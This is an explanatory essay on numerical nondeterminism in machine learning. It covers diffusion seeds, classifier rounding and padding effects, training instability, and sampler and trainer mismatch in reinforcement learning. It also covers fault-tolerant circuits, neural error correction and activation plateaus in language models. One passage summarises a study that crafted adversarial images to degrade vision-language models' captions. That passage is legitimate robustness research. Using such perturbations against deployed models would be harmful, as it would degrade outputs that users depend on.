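Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, the network sees real images mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. A noisy image is

x = a · (clean image) + b · (noise), with a² + b² = 1

To make a new image, the software starts with almost pure noise, where a is close to 0, and moves in steps towards a = 1. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, guided by the prompt. The software uses this prediction to estimate the clean image, then mixes the estimate with a little less noise than before.

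Take one pixel with a value of 0.9 at a step where a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. If the network predicts noise of 0.75, the estimate for the clean pixel is (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.75) / 0.6, or 0.5. If the next step has a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.85. The network then makes a new prediction from the whole updated image. (Many models work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end.)

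This sampler uses random numbers only at the start. Others replace part of the predicted noise with fresh noise at every step. In the example, the new pixel might be

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.75 + 0.36 · z = 0.76 + 0.36 · z

where z is a new draw from a standard bell curve. The total amount of noise is the same, because 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.6². With a sampler of this kind, the same starting noise can lead to different images unless the later draws also match. A fixed seed makes both kinds repeatable on the same system, because it sets the starting noise and any noise added later, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) explains.

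### What the seed decides

The prompt mostly determines what an image shows, while the seed strongly influences where things appear. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) tested this by prompting Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image model, for four objects of one type against a given background. It generated 512 images, one for every combination of eight seeds, eight object types and eight backgrounds, and the arrangement of the objects correlated strongly with the seed. This is probably because the early steps, when the image is still mostly noise, set the large shapes, and later steps fill in the detail.

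The seed can also affect whether the image matches the prompt. With seed 23, the objects often came out tiny or failed to appear properly, while seed 50 generally worked better. A seed matters only because of the noise it produces, so a good seed for one model may be a poor one for another.

The style and quality of generated images also depend partly on the seed. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found that some seeds consistently produced greyscale images, large areas of sky or visible borders. A classifier trained on the images predicted their seeds with over 99.9 percent accuracy.

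The same seed gives the same image on another machine only if both the noise and the arithmetic match. The noise can differ because some software uses different random number generators on CPUs and GPUs. The same seed then produces unrelated noise, which can completely change the image's layout. Users can avoid this by generating the noise on one type of processor and copying it to the other.

If two runs use the same noise, they differ only in rounding. In a language model, much of a rounding difference disappears when both runs choose the same token. A diffusion model doesn't choose tokens between steps, so the difference carries into the next step. It should usually be too small to see, and storing the finished image with 256 levels per colour removes some of it. But if the noisy image is about halfway between two compositions, a tiny difference early on could determine which one appears.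 Measuring how often this happens would require generating images from identical noise on different chips and comparing them.

### Classifiers near the boundary

A classifier computes a score for each category in a single pass and picks the highest, so a rounding difference has only one opportunity to change the outcome. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They changed the serving conditions while keeping the weights and texts fixed, and analysed the 158 that did clearly better than chance.

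In FP32, changing only the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and every probability moved by less than 0.001 percentage points. In BF16, some labels changed, mostly where the top two categories had close probabilities.

Kasa and colleagues prove that a label can't change if the gap between the top two categories' probabilities is more than twice the total probability that moves between categories. In the worst case, all of the probability that moves goes from the top category to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that amount. If one percentage point moves, a text with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent keeps its label, but one with 50.5 and 49.5 percent might not.

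A classifier's probabilities can change a lot even when few of its labels do. In BF16, changing only the batch size moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points. This matters for systems that act on the probability itself, such as a filter that blocks messages above a threshold.

Among the classifiers tested, generative ones were more sensitive than those based on BERT. A generative classifier calculates how likely the whole text would be under each category by adding up a score for every token, so rounding errors can build up with the length of the text. BERT-based classifiers score the categories directly. Switching from FP32 to BF16 changed about 1 percent of the generative classifiers' labels and none of the BERT-based classifiers' labels. Moving from a GPU in FP32 to a CPU with 8-bit arithmetic changed about 5.6 percent of labels for the generative classifiers and about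 0.3 percent for the BERT-based ones.

Padding had a larger effect than rounding in the study. Padding consists of empty tokens that servers often add to make all the texts in a batch equally long. For classifiers based on GPT-2, changing the amount of padding changed the label in about one in five comparisons. The padding came before the text and shifted the position number of every real token, so the network received a different input. Numbering only the real tokens fixes this if training uses the same rule, but more precise arithmetic would not.

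### Images designed to cause rounding errors

Some models read images and answer questions about them in text. Wong, Sun and Sinha (2026), in *Induced Numerical Instability*, tried to make such models fail by altering their input images. They adjusted each image to make the model's internal values as large as possible, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. No colour value could change by more than 16 of its 255 steps.

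Altering photographs from the MSCOCO dataset to increase numerical error cut the caption score of one model, Idefics3-8B, from 0.664 to 0.273. A higher score means a closer match to captions written by people. Random changes within the same limit lowered the score only to 0.649. Because the altered images were optimised to cause error, these results don't show how often ordinary images cause problems.

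The results also don't show that rounding caused most of the damage. Wong and colleagues repeated the test in three number formats with another model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and found these caption scores:

| Image | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Random noise | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| Optimised to raise numerical error | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.906 |

FP32 restored none of the lost score, so rounding was probably not the main cause. Wong and colleagues distinguish rounding errors from a second kind of instability, where a small change in the input would change the output a lot even with exact arithmetic. This second kind probably accounts for nearly all of the loss. The scores for unaltered images are a better guide to normal use, and they hardly depend on the number format, although individual captions may still have changed.

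### Changing one bit before training

In its simplest form, each training update to a network's weights is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · gₜ(wₜ)

Here wₜ is the list of weights after t updates, gₜ is the gradient (the direction in which the error on the current batch of examples increases fastest), and η sets the step size. The gradient depends on the current weights, so a difference in one update affects all later ones.

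Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained the same small image classifier twice. The runs differed only in one weight, which they changed by the smallest amount FP32 allows. After one pass through the training data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.6 and 25.7 percent. After three passes they were 30.9 and 41.3 percent. At the end of training, after 500 passes, they were 90.0 and 90.1 percent.

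They then trained 100 networks for each source of randomness and compared them on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images labelled differently by two networks |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| Low-level GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
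| Order of the training data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The size of the initial difference hardly matters because training amplifies it until the networks differ about as much as two networks trained with unrelated seeds. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, pairs of networks gave different labels for 20.6 percent of images after a one-bit change and 20.7 percent when all sources of randomness varied. A small language model showed the same pattern. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, a one-bit change did not alter any test predictions.

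In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) compared two networks that differed only in a single starting weight, which was multiplied by 1.001 in one of them. After long training, the two networks gave different labels for 5.14 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with different seeds. Using a different number format for only the first update had a similar effect. After short training, changing one weight had less effect than changing the seed.

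The timing of the change also matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network to a chosen point, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and finished training both with identical data and randomness. They compared the results by mixing the two sets of weights in various proportions. If a mixture predicts much worse than the two networks do, training has led them to separate solutions. Changing a single weight reliably led to separate solutions when done early in training, but not when done later. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar result for a change of size 10⁻⁷.

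Summers and Dinneen found that networks still varied nearly as much when the randomness began only after 50 of the 500 passes. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Kwok and colleagues, who made a single change, because Summers and Dinneen allowed new random differences at every later update.

Kwok and colleagues also found that pre-trained networks, which have already learned from other data, were far more stable than networks starting from random weights. Fine-tuning an existing model should therefore be less sensitive to tiny differences than training one from scratch. But stability varied a lot between tasks, and more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

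### Why accuracy holds while predictions change

Two networks can disagree on a tenth of the test images and still have nearly the same accuracy because their errors are almost independent from image to image. Jordan trained 60,000 networks that differed only in their seeds. Of these, 36.2 percent labelled one test image correctly and 60.7 percent labelled another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97 percent (0.362 × 0.607) would label both correctly, and 21.83 percent did.

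The formula for repeated sampling therefore applies here too, with pᵢ as the share of trained networks that label image i correctly. It predicts a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. When a network does unusually well on one set of images, it is mostly by chance. The quarter of networks that scored best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Training many copies and keeping the one with the highest score would therefore add almost no accuracy on new images of the same kind.

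Jordan also discusses why two networks tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong. Suppose that 70 percent of the images that 70 percent of trained networks would label "cat" are cats, and that the same holds for other percentages and labels. A second network then agrees with the first as often as the true label does, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. This fits Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 results, where the error rate was 10 percent and the disagreement rate was 10.7 percent. It fits their ImageNet results less well, where the error rate was 28.1 percent and the disagreement rate was 20.7 percent.

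Errors are not always independent. After only four passes through the data, accuracy in Jordan's test had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 predicted for independent errors, so some networks really were better than others. True accuracy also varied more on images unlike the training data. For networks trained on the photographs in ImageNet, Jordan estimates that its standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 points on sketches. A single training run is therefore a less reliable guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs.

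An overall average can also hide large changes within a category. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which low-level computing differences alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent and accuracy on a single category by up to 52.4 percent. Even with only 100 test images in a category, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so a change of about 50 points would mean that many images in the category switched between right and wrong together. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Pham and colleagues found that deliberate randomness, such as random starting weights and data order, changed overall accuracy by up to 10.8 percent.

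### When the sampler and the trainer round differently

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs adds another form of feedback. The model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next answers. Researchers call the model's current probabilities its policy, and training is on-policy if the answers come from the same policy that is being updated.

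In reinforcement learning, developers often use a fast serving program to generate the model's answers and a separate training program to update its weights. The two programs use the same weights but may round differently. If the serving program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.52, the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

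Importance weighting corrects for this. Let μ(y) be the probability of answer y in the serving program and π(y) its probability in the training program. The trainer multiplies each answer's contribution f(y) by π(y)/μ(y), which gives the right average:

Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · f(y) = Σ π(y) · f(y)

The token in the example would have a weight of 0.52/0.50, or 1.04. The weight of a whole answer is the product of its token weights, so small mismatches can compound into a large one. Developers may therefore weight tokens separately or cap the weights, which makes training steadier but the correction less exact.

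Thinking Machines compared three training runs on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They tracked the KL divergence between the two programs, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and is zero when they match.

| Run | KL divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Spiked partway through | Collapsed |
| Importance weighting | About 0.001, with occasional spikes | Training ran smoothly |
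| Exactly matching arithmetic | 0 throughout | Training ran smoothly |

If 0.001 is an average per token and the differences are independent, the weight of a 4,096-token answer would typically be too high or too low by a factor of more than ten.

Thinking Machines first used batch-invariant kernels to make the sampler's results reproducible, because a trainer can't match numbers that vary between runs. It then changed the training program so that its results matched the sampler's to the last bit.

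In the uncorrected run, the divergence spiked at about the same time as the reward collapsed, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused the other. The run with exactly matching arithmetic trained smoothly, which is better evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse. But each method had only one run, and training can amplify tiny differences, so the experiment doesn't show how often uncorrected training collapses.

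Matching the two programs is harder when they split the model across different numbers of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues designed their fixed addition tree to solve this problem. Mixture-of-experts models may need particular care, since the same token could go to different experts during sampling and training.

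## How do digital circuits and neurons compute reliably with unreliable parts?

Small errors can grow in a system that keeps reusing its own results, such as a training run. Digital computers also reuse their results, billions of times a second, and their parts are noisy, but they compute reliably because each part removes small errors before passing a signal on. Neurons are much noisier than transistors, and the brain may use related methods.

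### How a logic gate restores a signal

Suppose a circuit uses the voltage on a wire to represent the brightness of a pixel, from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a course text, describes how errors build up when this signal passes through a chain of components that should copy it. Each component adds a small error, and later ones can't remove it, because a 0.5-volt signal that has drifted to 0.51 volts is identical to the correct signal for a slightly brighter pixel. If every component adds a thousandth of a volt, the signal is off by a tenth of a volt after 100 components.

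Digital circuits represent 0 and 1 as two ranges of voltage with a gap between them. The gates that combine these values must output voltages in narrower ranges than they accept as input. In an example from MIT's *The digital abstraction*, a gate accepts anything up to 3.5 volts as a 0 and anything from 5 volts up as a 1, but it must output at most 1 volt for a 0 and at least 6 volts for a 1. A 0 can therefore pick up 2.5 volts of noise on its way to the next gate, or a 1 can lose 1 volt, and the next gate will still read it correctly. Each gate also sends out a fresh signal, so the noise doesn't accumulate.

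This requires amplification. Between inputs of 3.5 and 5 volts, the output has to change by at least 5 volts, more than three times as much as the input. Within the two valid ranges, changes in the input hardly affect the output. A restoring gate therefore suppresses small errors near a valid value and magnifies them near the boundary. (Choosing the top token has a similar effect on rounding differences, which matter only when two tokens are nearly tied.)

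### Three copies and a vote

Restoration doesn't help if a gate produces a clean 1 when it should have produced a 0. One remedy is to have three copies do the same calculation and let a voting circuit pass on the majority's value. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

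P(wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so the vote is wrong about once in 3,400 times, compared with once in 100 for a single copy. The vote is no better than one copy at p = 0.5, and worse above that.

The gain depends heavily on the copies failing independently. Suppose each copy still fails 1 percent of the time, but a tenth of these failures come from a shared cause, such as a power dip, that hits all three at once. The vote then fails about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as with independent failures, and adding more copies can't bring the rate below 0.1 percent.

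Reliability also depends on how much of the calculation happens between votes. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) considers a computer with a 37 percent chance of finishing its task without a breakdown. Using three whole computers with one vote at the end would lower that chance to 31 percent. Splitting the computer into 67 modules and triplicating each one, with voting circuits that are 99.9 percent reliable, would raise it to 95 percent. The chance peaks at 98.8 percent with about 1,000 modules. Beyond that, failures in the voting circuits outweigh the benefit of further splitting.

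### What if the voting circuit fails too?

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked whether a machine can be reliable if every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors. Let η be the probability that each of the three inputs to a vote is wrong, and ε the probability that the voting gate outputs the opposite of the majority. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding the two cases gives

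η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Suppose the signal passes through many such votes in a row, each with three independent inputs from the stage before. The table gives the percentage of wrong signals if 10 percent are wrong at the start.

| Votes so far | Gate fails 1% of the time | Gate fails 8% of the time | Gate fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 21.7 |
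| 2 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 10.6 | 35.8 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 10.7 | 50.0 |

In the first two columns, the error rate settles slightly above the gate's own failure rate, however long the chain is. In the last column, it drifts to 50 percent, where the signal carries no information.

Voting can reduce errors only if the gate's own failure rate, ε, is below 1/6. Let η = ½ − d, where d measures how much better than a coin toss each input is. A perfect vote turns d into 1.5d − 2d³, and the gate's failures multiply this by 1 − 2ε. When d is small, it grows only if 1.5 × (1 − 2ε) is greater than 1, so ε must be less than 1/6. Above that rate, d shrinks at every stage. As with the logic gate, the corrector has to amplify differences near the boundary, and too much noise cancels the amplification.

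This limit applies to gates that only compare copies. The inputs to a gate that computes something may correctly differ, and an error in any of them can spoil the result. Each computing step can therefore roughly triple the error rate, and voting has to undo that increase. As a result, von Neumann's first full construction needed gates that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. It was also impractical, because each additional layer of the circuit tripled the number of gates, and a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 10⁷⁶ of them.

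Von Neumann's more practical scheme, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same value. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93 percent of its wires are on and as a 0 if at most 7 percent are. Each computing step adds errors, so a restoring step follows it. The restoring step shuffles the wires to keep errors with a common origin out of the same vote, then groups the wires in threes and takes a majority vote in each group. If the gates in this step worked perfectly, a bundle with 20 percent of its wires wrong would have 10.4 percent wrong after one round and 3 percent after two.

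Von Neumann calculated that if gates fail 0.5 percent of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires would malfunction in about 3 percent of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 wires in only a few of every ten billion. If gates fail more than 1.07 percent of the time, however, adding wires cannot make the bundle reliable.

Failure thresholds depend on the type of gate and the design of the circuit. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), later work by Evans and Schulman shows that no design with three-input gates can compute reliably if the gates fail more than about 21 percent of the time. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) points out that improved constructions still alternate between computing and correcting errors.

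### Error-correcting memory

Stored information also decays unless something maintains it, as Gács (1986) emphasises. If a memory circuit rewrites a bit 1,000 times with a 0.1 percent chance of flipping it each time, the bit is right only 57 percent of the time at the end. Error-correcting memory adds check bits so that it can find and reverse a flip. A simple version arranges 64 bits in a square of eight rows and eight columns. Each row and column has a check bit, set so that the number of ones is even. If one bit flips, its row and column both become odd, and they cross at the faulty bit. With two flips, the memory can tell that something is wrong but not which bits to change, so it has to correct single flips before others join them. (Practical codes are more economical. A common one protects 64 bits with 8 check bits instead of 16.)

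### Noise in neurons

Neurons communicate mainly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction with another neuron, it can release chemicals that change the other neuron's voltage. This release is partly random and often fails. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) treats a failure rate of about 50 percent as realistic. The voltage also fluctuates because ion channels, tiny pores in the cell's membrane that let charged particles through, open and close at random.

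A neuron fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. The spike is about the same size however far the voltage went past the threshold, and the membrane regenerates it along the nerve fibre, so it arrives at full strength. As with a logic gate, small fluctuations therefore don't affect whether the neuron fires unless its voltage is near the threshold.

But the message may lie in the number or timing of the spikes. Von Neumann noted that nerves seem to express quantities by the density of pulses, which is closer to an analog signal than a digital one. If a neuron fires 22 times in a second when it should fire 20, each spike is well formed, but as with the pixel voltage, the result is a valid signal for a slightly different quantity.

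### Averaging over many neurons

The brain can reduce noise by averaging over many neurons that carry the same quantity. If each of N neurons has independent noise with standard deviation σ, their average has standard deviation σ/√N. Averaging 100 neurons therefore reduces the noise tenfold, and averaging 10,000 reduces it a hundredfold. The same applies to synapses. If a spike reaches 100 synapses and each independently has a 50 percent chance of releasing neurotransmitter, about 50 will release it, give or take 5.

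Averaging protects against noise much less than voting on digital values does. If 21 copies of a bit are each wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about once in 740,000 times. Averaging the outputs of 21 neurons reduces the noise by a factor of only 4.6.

Shared noise limits averaging further. If the noise in each pair of neurons has correlation ρ, the noise in the average is

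σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between neurons, the standard deviation of their average never falls below 0.32σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a single neuron's noise, and 100 neurons already come close to that limit. Averaging also cannot restore a quantity to an exact value, so the remaining noise passes to the next stage.

### Networks that settle into stored patterns

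A network with feedback can compute more reliably if only certain patterns of activity are stable. These patterns are called attractors because the network moves towards them from nearby states. The best-known example is the Hopfield network, a simplified model of memory. Each unit has a value of +1 or −1 and repeatedly updates it according to a weighted sum of the other units' values.

Suppose ten units store one pattern x, with a weight of xᵢxⱼ between units i and j. If unit i takes the sign of its weighted sum, its new value is

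sᵢ = sign(Σ xᵢxⱼsⱼ) = xᵢ · sign(Σ xⱼsⱼ)

where the sums run over the other units. If two of the ten units are wrong, the agreements outnumber the disagreements, so the last sum is positive and every unit takes its correct value. If six are wrong, the sum is negative and the network settles into the exact opposite of the stored pattern, which is also stable.

Hopfield networks can store and correct only about as many arbitrary patterns as they have units. *Bipartite expander Hopfield networks as self-decoding high-capacity error correcting codes* proves that a specially structured network can have exponentially many stable states and still correct errors.

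Researchers have also applied the idea to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. In *Pattern completion in symmetric threshold-linear networks* (2015), a simple simulated network recovered a position close to the true one from incomplete or faulty place-cell activity. The paper states that the network is not meant to be an accurate model of the hippocampus, the brain region that contains these cells.

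### Codes based on grid cells

Von Neumann's scheme needs parts that rarely fail. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch recalls in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy at having to assume better neurons than he could expect in real brains. Zlokapa and colleagues proposed a way to avoid this assumption, based on grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are.

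A grid cell fires at regularly spaced locations, so its activity fits many positions. Groups of cells with different spacings narrow them down, much as several clocks with different dials could. Take three dials that repeat every 3, 5 and 7 steps. Position 8 reads 2 on the first dial, 3 on the second and 1 on the third. Dividing each reading by the length of its dial gives a phase φ between 0 and 1. To decode noisy phases, the network gives every possible position x a score and picks the highest:

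score(x) = Σ cos[2π(x/λⱼ − φⱼ)]

Here λⱼ is the length of dial j, and a perfect match scores 3. Suppose the only possible positions are the whole numbers from 0 to 14, and noise changes the readings for position 8 to 2.25, 2.75 and 1.4. Position 8 scores 2.75 and the runner-up, position 2, scores 2.31, so the decoder recovers exactly 8 and removes the noise completely. This works because the three dials could distinguish 105 positions and the code uses only 15.

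The later version of *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* proves that networks of noisy neurons can carry out any logical calculation with as small an error as desired, even though the decoding and re-encoding neurons are noisy too. Random noise in each neuron's output and the rate at which synapses fail to transmit must both stay below fixed thresholds. Much smaller errors then require only modestly more neurons, whereas making the noise ten times smaller by plain averaging takes 100 times as many.

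Zlokapa and colleagues estimated that real neurons meet these thresholds, but this is not part of their proof. In a simulated network with ten spacings and 3,000 copies of each, the code tolerated a noise level of about 1.4 and a synaptic failure rate of about 70 percent. Their figures for real neurons are about 0.5 and 50 percent. The first version of *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* claimed only that the threshold and biological noise were of the same order of magnitude.

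The 70 percent tolerance and von Neumann's 1/6 apply to different kinds of fault. His gates fail by sending the opposite value, while a failed synapse sends nothing. If 3,000 synapses each fail 70 percent of the time, about 30 percent of the signal still gets through, and this share typically varies by less than 1 percentage point. This much redundancy probably explains much of the tolerance.

The proof also assumes that the noise is independent from neuron to neuron and follows a bell curve, and that each encoded quantity takes one of a fixed set of values. The network's connections are designed, and it calculates with the grid code, whereas experiments have found grid cells representing position. The result shows that neurons as noisy as real ones could in principle compute reliably, but Zlokapa and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the brain computes this way.

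### Chaos in the brain

Some neural activity amplifies small disturbances instead of correcting them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence of this at scales from single neurons to the whole brain, much of it from a 2003 review. In one experiment on connected guinea pig neurons, small differences doubled about every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, a difference would grow a thousandfold to a millionfold in a tenth of a second, as long as it stayed small.

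The same tissue can be orderly or chaotic depending on the situation. When researchers flashed a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, it responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the response repeated only every two flashes, above twelve only every four, and above fifteen it became chaotic. The evidence for chaos in the brain as a whole is disputed, because recordings from outside the skull can't easily distinguish complex chaos from noise. Epileptic seizures, however, are clearly chaotic.

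This evidence makes it unlikely that the brain corrects every small disturbance, though it doesn't contradict the proof about grid codes, which concerns specially designed networks. AI Impacts concludes that chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour are both possible at every scale, and notes that averaging at an orderly middle scale could keep chaos at smaller scales from affecting larger ones. Chaos and error correction may even work together. In rabbits, activity in the brain region that processes smells is normally chaotic, but a familiar smell makes it settle into a regular pattern specific to that smell.

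### When does error correction explain reliability?

Four conditions have to hold before error correction can explain why a system is reliable:

1. The system has a set of valid states with gaps between them. If every state is valid, as with the pixel voltage, nothing distinguishes an error from a different message.
2. Some step moves disturbed states back to valid ones, and does so before errors build up. An experimenter can test this by disturbing the system and checking whether the disturbance shrinks.
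3. The errors are small enough to leave the state nearest to the right valid one. If the system relies on copies, their errors also have to be independent enough that most copies are right.
4. The system has enough redundancy, such as extra wires, check bits or neurons, and the correcting parts are themselves reliable enough.

A system that doesn't meet these conditions can still be reliable, for instance if the noise is too weak to change the result.

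Even where all four usually hold, a corrector returns the nearest valid state, which may not be the right one. Suppose three bits in the square of 64 flip, at three corners of a rectangle. Two of the flips share a row and two share a column, so that row and that column still have an even count. The only odd row and odd column cross at the fourth corner, where the bit is correct. The memory flips that bit, and all the checks pass even though four bits are wrong.

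## Do language models correct errors in their own activations?

Choosing a token is the one step in a language model that clearly works like error correction. Suppose rounding gives the top token a logit of 20 in one run and 20.125 in another. As long as both runs choose that token, both use the same stored vector, its embedding, as the next input. This removes the difference, just as a logic gate turns a drifting voltage back into a clean 0 or 1.

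The token doesn't restore the cached values for earlier tokens, which keep their rounding differences, so Khan and R had to recompute those values to make every text match.

It is harder to tell whether a model also corrects errors before it chooses a token. The evidence comes from its activations, the numbers its layers compute as they turn the input into logits.

### Feeding back a blend instead of a token

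In some recent methods, a model reasons without choosing a token at each step. One of them, Soft Thinking, averages the embeddings of the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and uses the result as the next input. If "tea" has a probability of 0.7 and "wine" 0.3, the next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "tea" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "wine". A rounding difference that changes the probabilities therefore also changes the next input.

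How much of an error passes through depends on the margin and the temperature T. With two tokens, a small change d in the margin changes the leading token's share of the blend by about d × p(1 − p)/T, where p is that token's probability. The table gives p(1 − p)/T.

| Margin | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.005 | about 10⁻¹² |

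At temperature 0.1, the blend barely responds when one token leads clearly but responds strongly at a tie. Similarly, a logic gate's output is nearly flat within the valid input ranges and changes steeply between them. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, derives a similar rule for the whole vocabulary. As the temperature approaches zero, the blend becomes a single token, except at exact ties.

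Jones first studied a simplified loop with a fixed prompt and a single blend that the model replaces at every step. Depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added to the model's internal state, the loop either settled into a short repeating text or wandered chaotically. Jones ran each loop twice in the high-precision FP64 format, changing only how the GPU batched the loops. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most likely tokens eventually differed between the two runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

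The repeating loops correct small rounding errors, but the text they return to is useless. Jones proved that, at one setting, states close enough to the loop that repeats "is it" or the one that repeats "The existence" converge to that loop. In BF16, where rounding errors are much larger, the two runs separated within a step or two in nearly every loop, including the repeating ones.

### Resetting the state at every step

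Jones also tested whether these differences change the models' answers. Two Qwen2.5 models used a short Soft Thinking procedure to add pairs of two-digit numbers, with each sum run once alone and once in a batch with three others. Of 96 answers, 56 percent changed for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for the 7-billion one. Under greedy decoding, none changed for the smaller model and 10 for the larger. At a higher temperature, the models answered 90 and 96 of the sums correctly and no answer changed, so blends are not always this fragile.

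In a further test on 128 new sums in BF16, Jones removed the difference carried over from earlier steps. Before every step, Jones replaced the model's cached values and logits with those from a reference run that had processed the same sum alone. The share of changed answers fell from 47 percent to 0.8 percent for the smaller model and from 41 percent to zero for the larger one, so the rounding in a single step rarely changed an answer unless its error was passed on to later steps.

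This reset is more powerful than choosing a token because it copies the correct state from another run. Choosing a token has to remove the error without such a copy, and it leaves the cache unchanged. The test was also exploratory, and it used settings at which the models often gave wrong answers or no answer.

Another experiment compared blends with tokens directly. Qwen2.5-7B solved 256 GSM8K problems in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8.

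| What the model received as its next input | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Blends | 21% |
| The same recorded blends in both runs | 6% |
| Only the likeliest token, in the Soft Thinking procedure | 17.6% |
| The likeliest token, in ordinary greedy decoding | 2.3% |

Replacing blends with tokens made no clear difference within the Soft Thinking procedure. Ordinary greedy decoding also feeds back the most likely token, so something else must explain why its answers were so much more stable. The second row shows that identical inputs can lead to different answers, because rounding differences remain in the cache and in later arithmetic.

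One likely factor is whether the model finishes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 89 percent of the problems correctly with greedy decoding, but at most 30 percent with Soft Thinking. In three reasoning models that did better, changing the batch altered 161 answers with blends and 132 with sampled tokens. Nearly all of these changes were on problems where the model reached a length limit in at least one run. On problems the model finished both times, 3 of 480 answers changed with blends and none of 477 with tokens. A longer limit did not remove the problem in the one model Jones retested, so these figures don't show how stable completed reasoning is in general.

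### What is an activation plateau?

Researchers look for error correction inside a network by deliberately disturbing its activations. They usually disturb the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers. In a typical experiment, they record the vector after an early layer, alter it slightly, run the remaining layers on the altered version, and measure how much the result changes.

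One way to change the vector a without changing its length is to turn it by an angle α towards a chosen direction:

a(α) = cos(α) · a + sin(α) · ‖a‖ · d

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, and d is a unit vector perpendicular to a. A turn of 10 degrees moves the vector by 17 percent of its length, while rounding to BF16 changes a number by less than half a percent. An activation plateau is a range of small angles over which the result hardly changes, before it starts to change quickly beyond a certain angle.

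Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for plateaus in a model's output between pairs of prompts. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". They took the vector at the last word of each prompt, after the first layer, and moved from one vector to the other in small steps. The output stayed almost constant, jumped near the middle, and then stayed almost constant again. The predicted next word changed from "quiet" to "a" at the jump.

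The flat parts are called stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Untrained models had no clear jump, so the regions must come from what a model learns, not from its design alone. Several other model families gave similar results. Gemma was an exception, although later work measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

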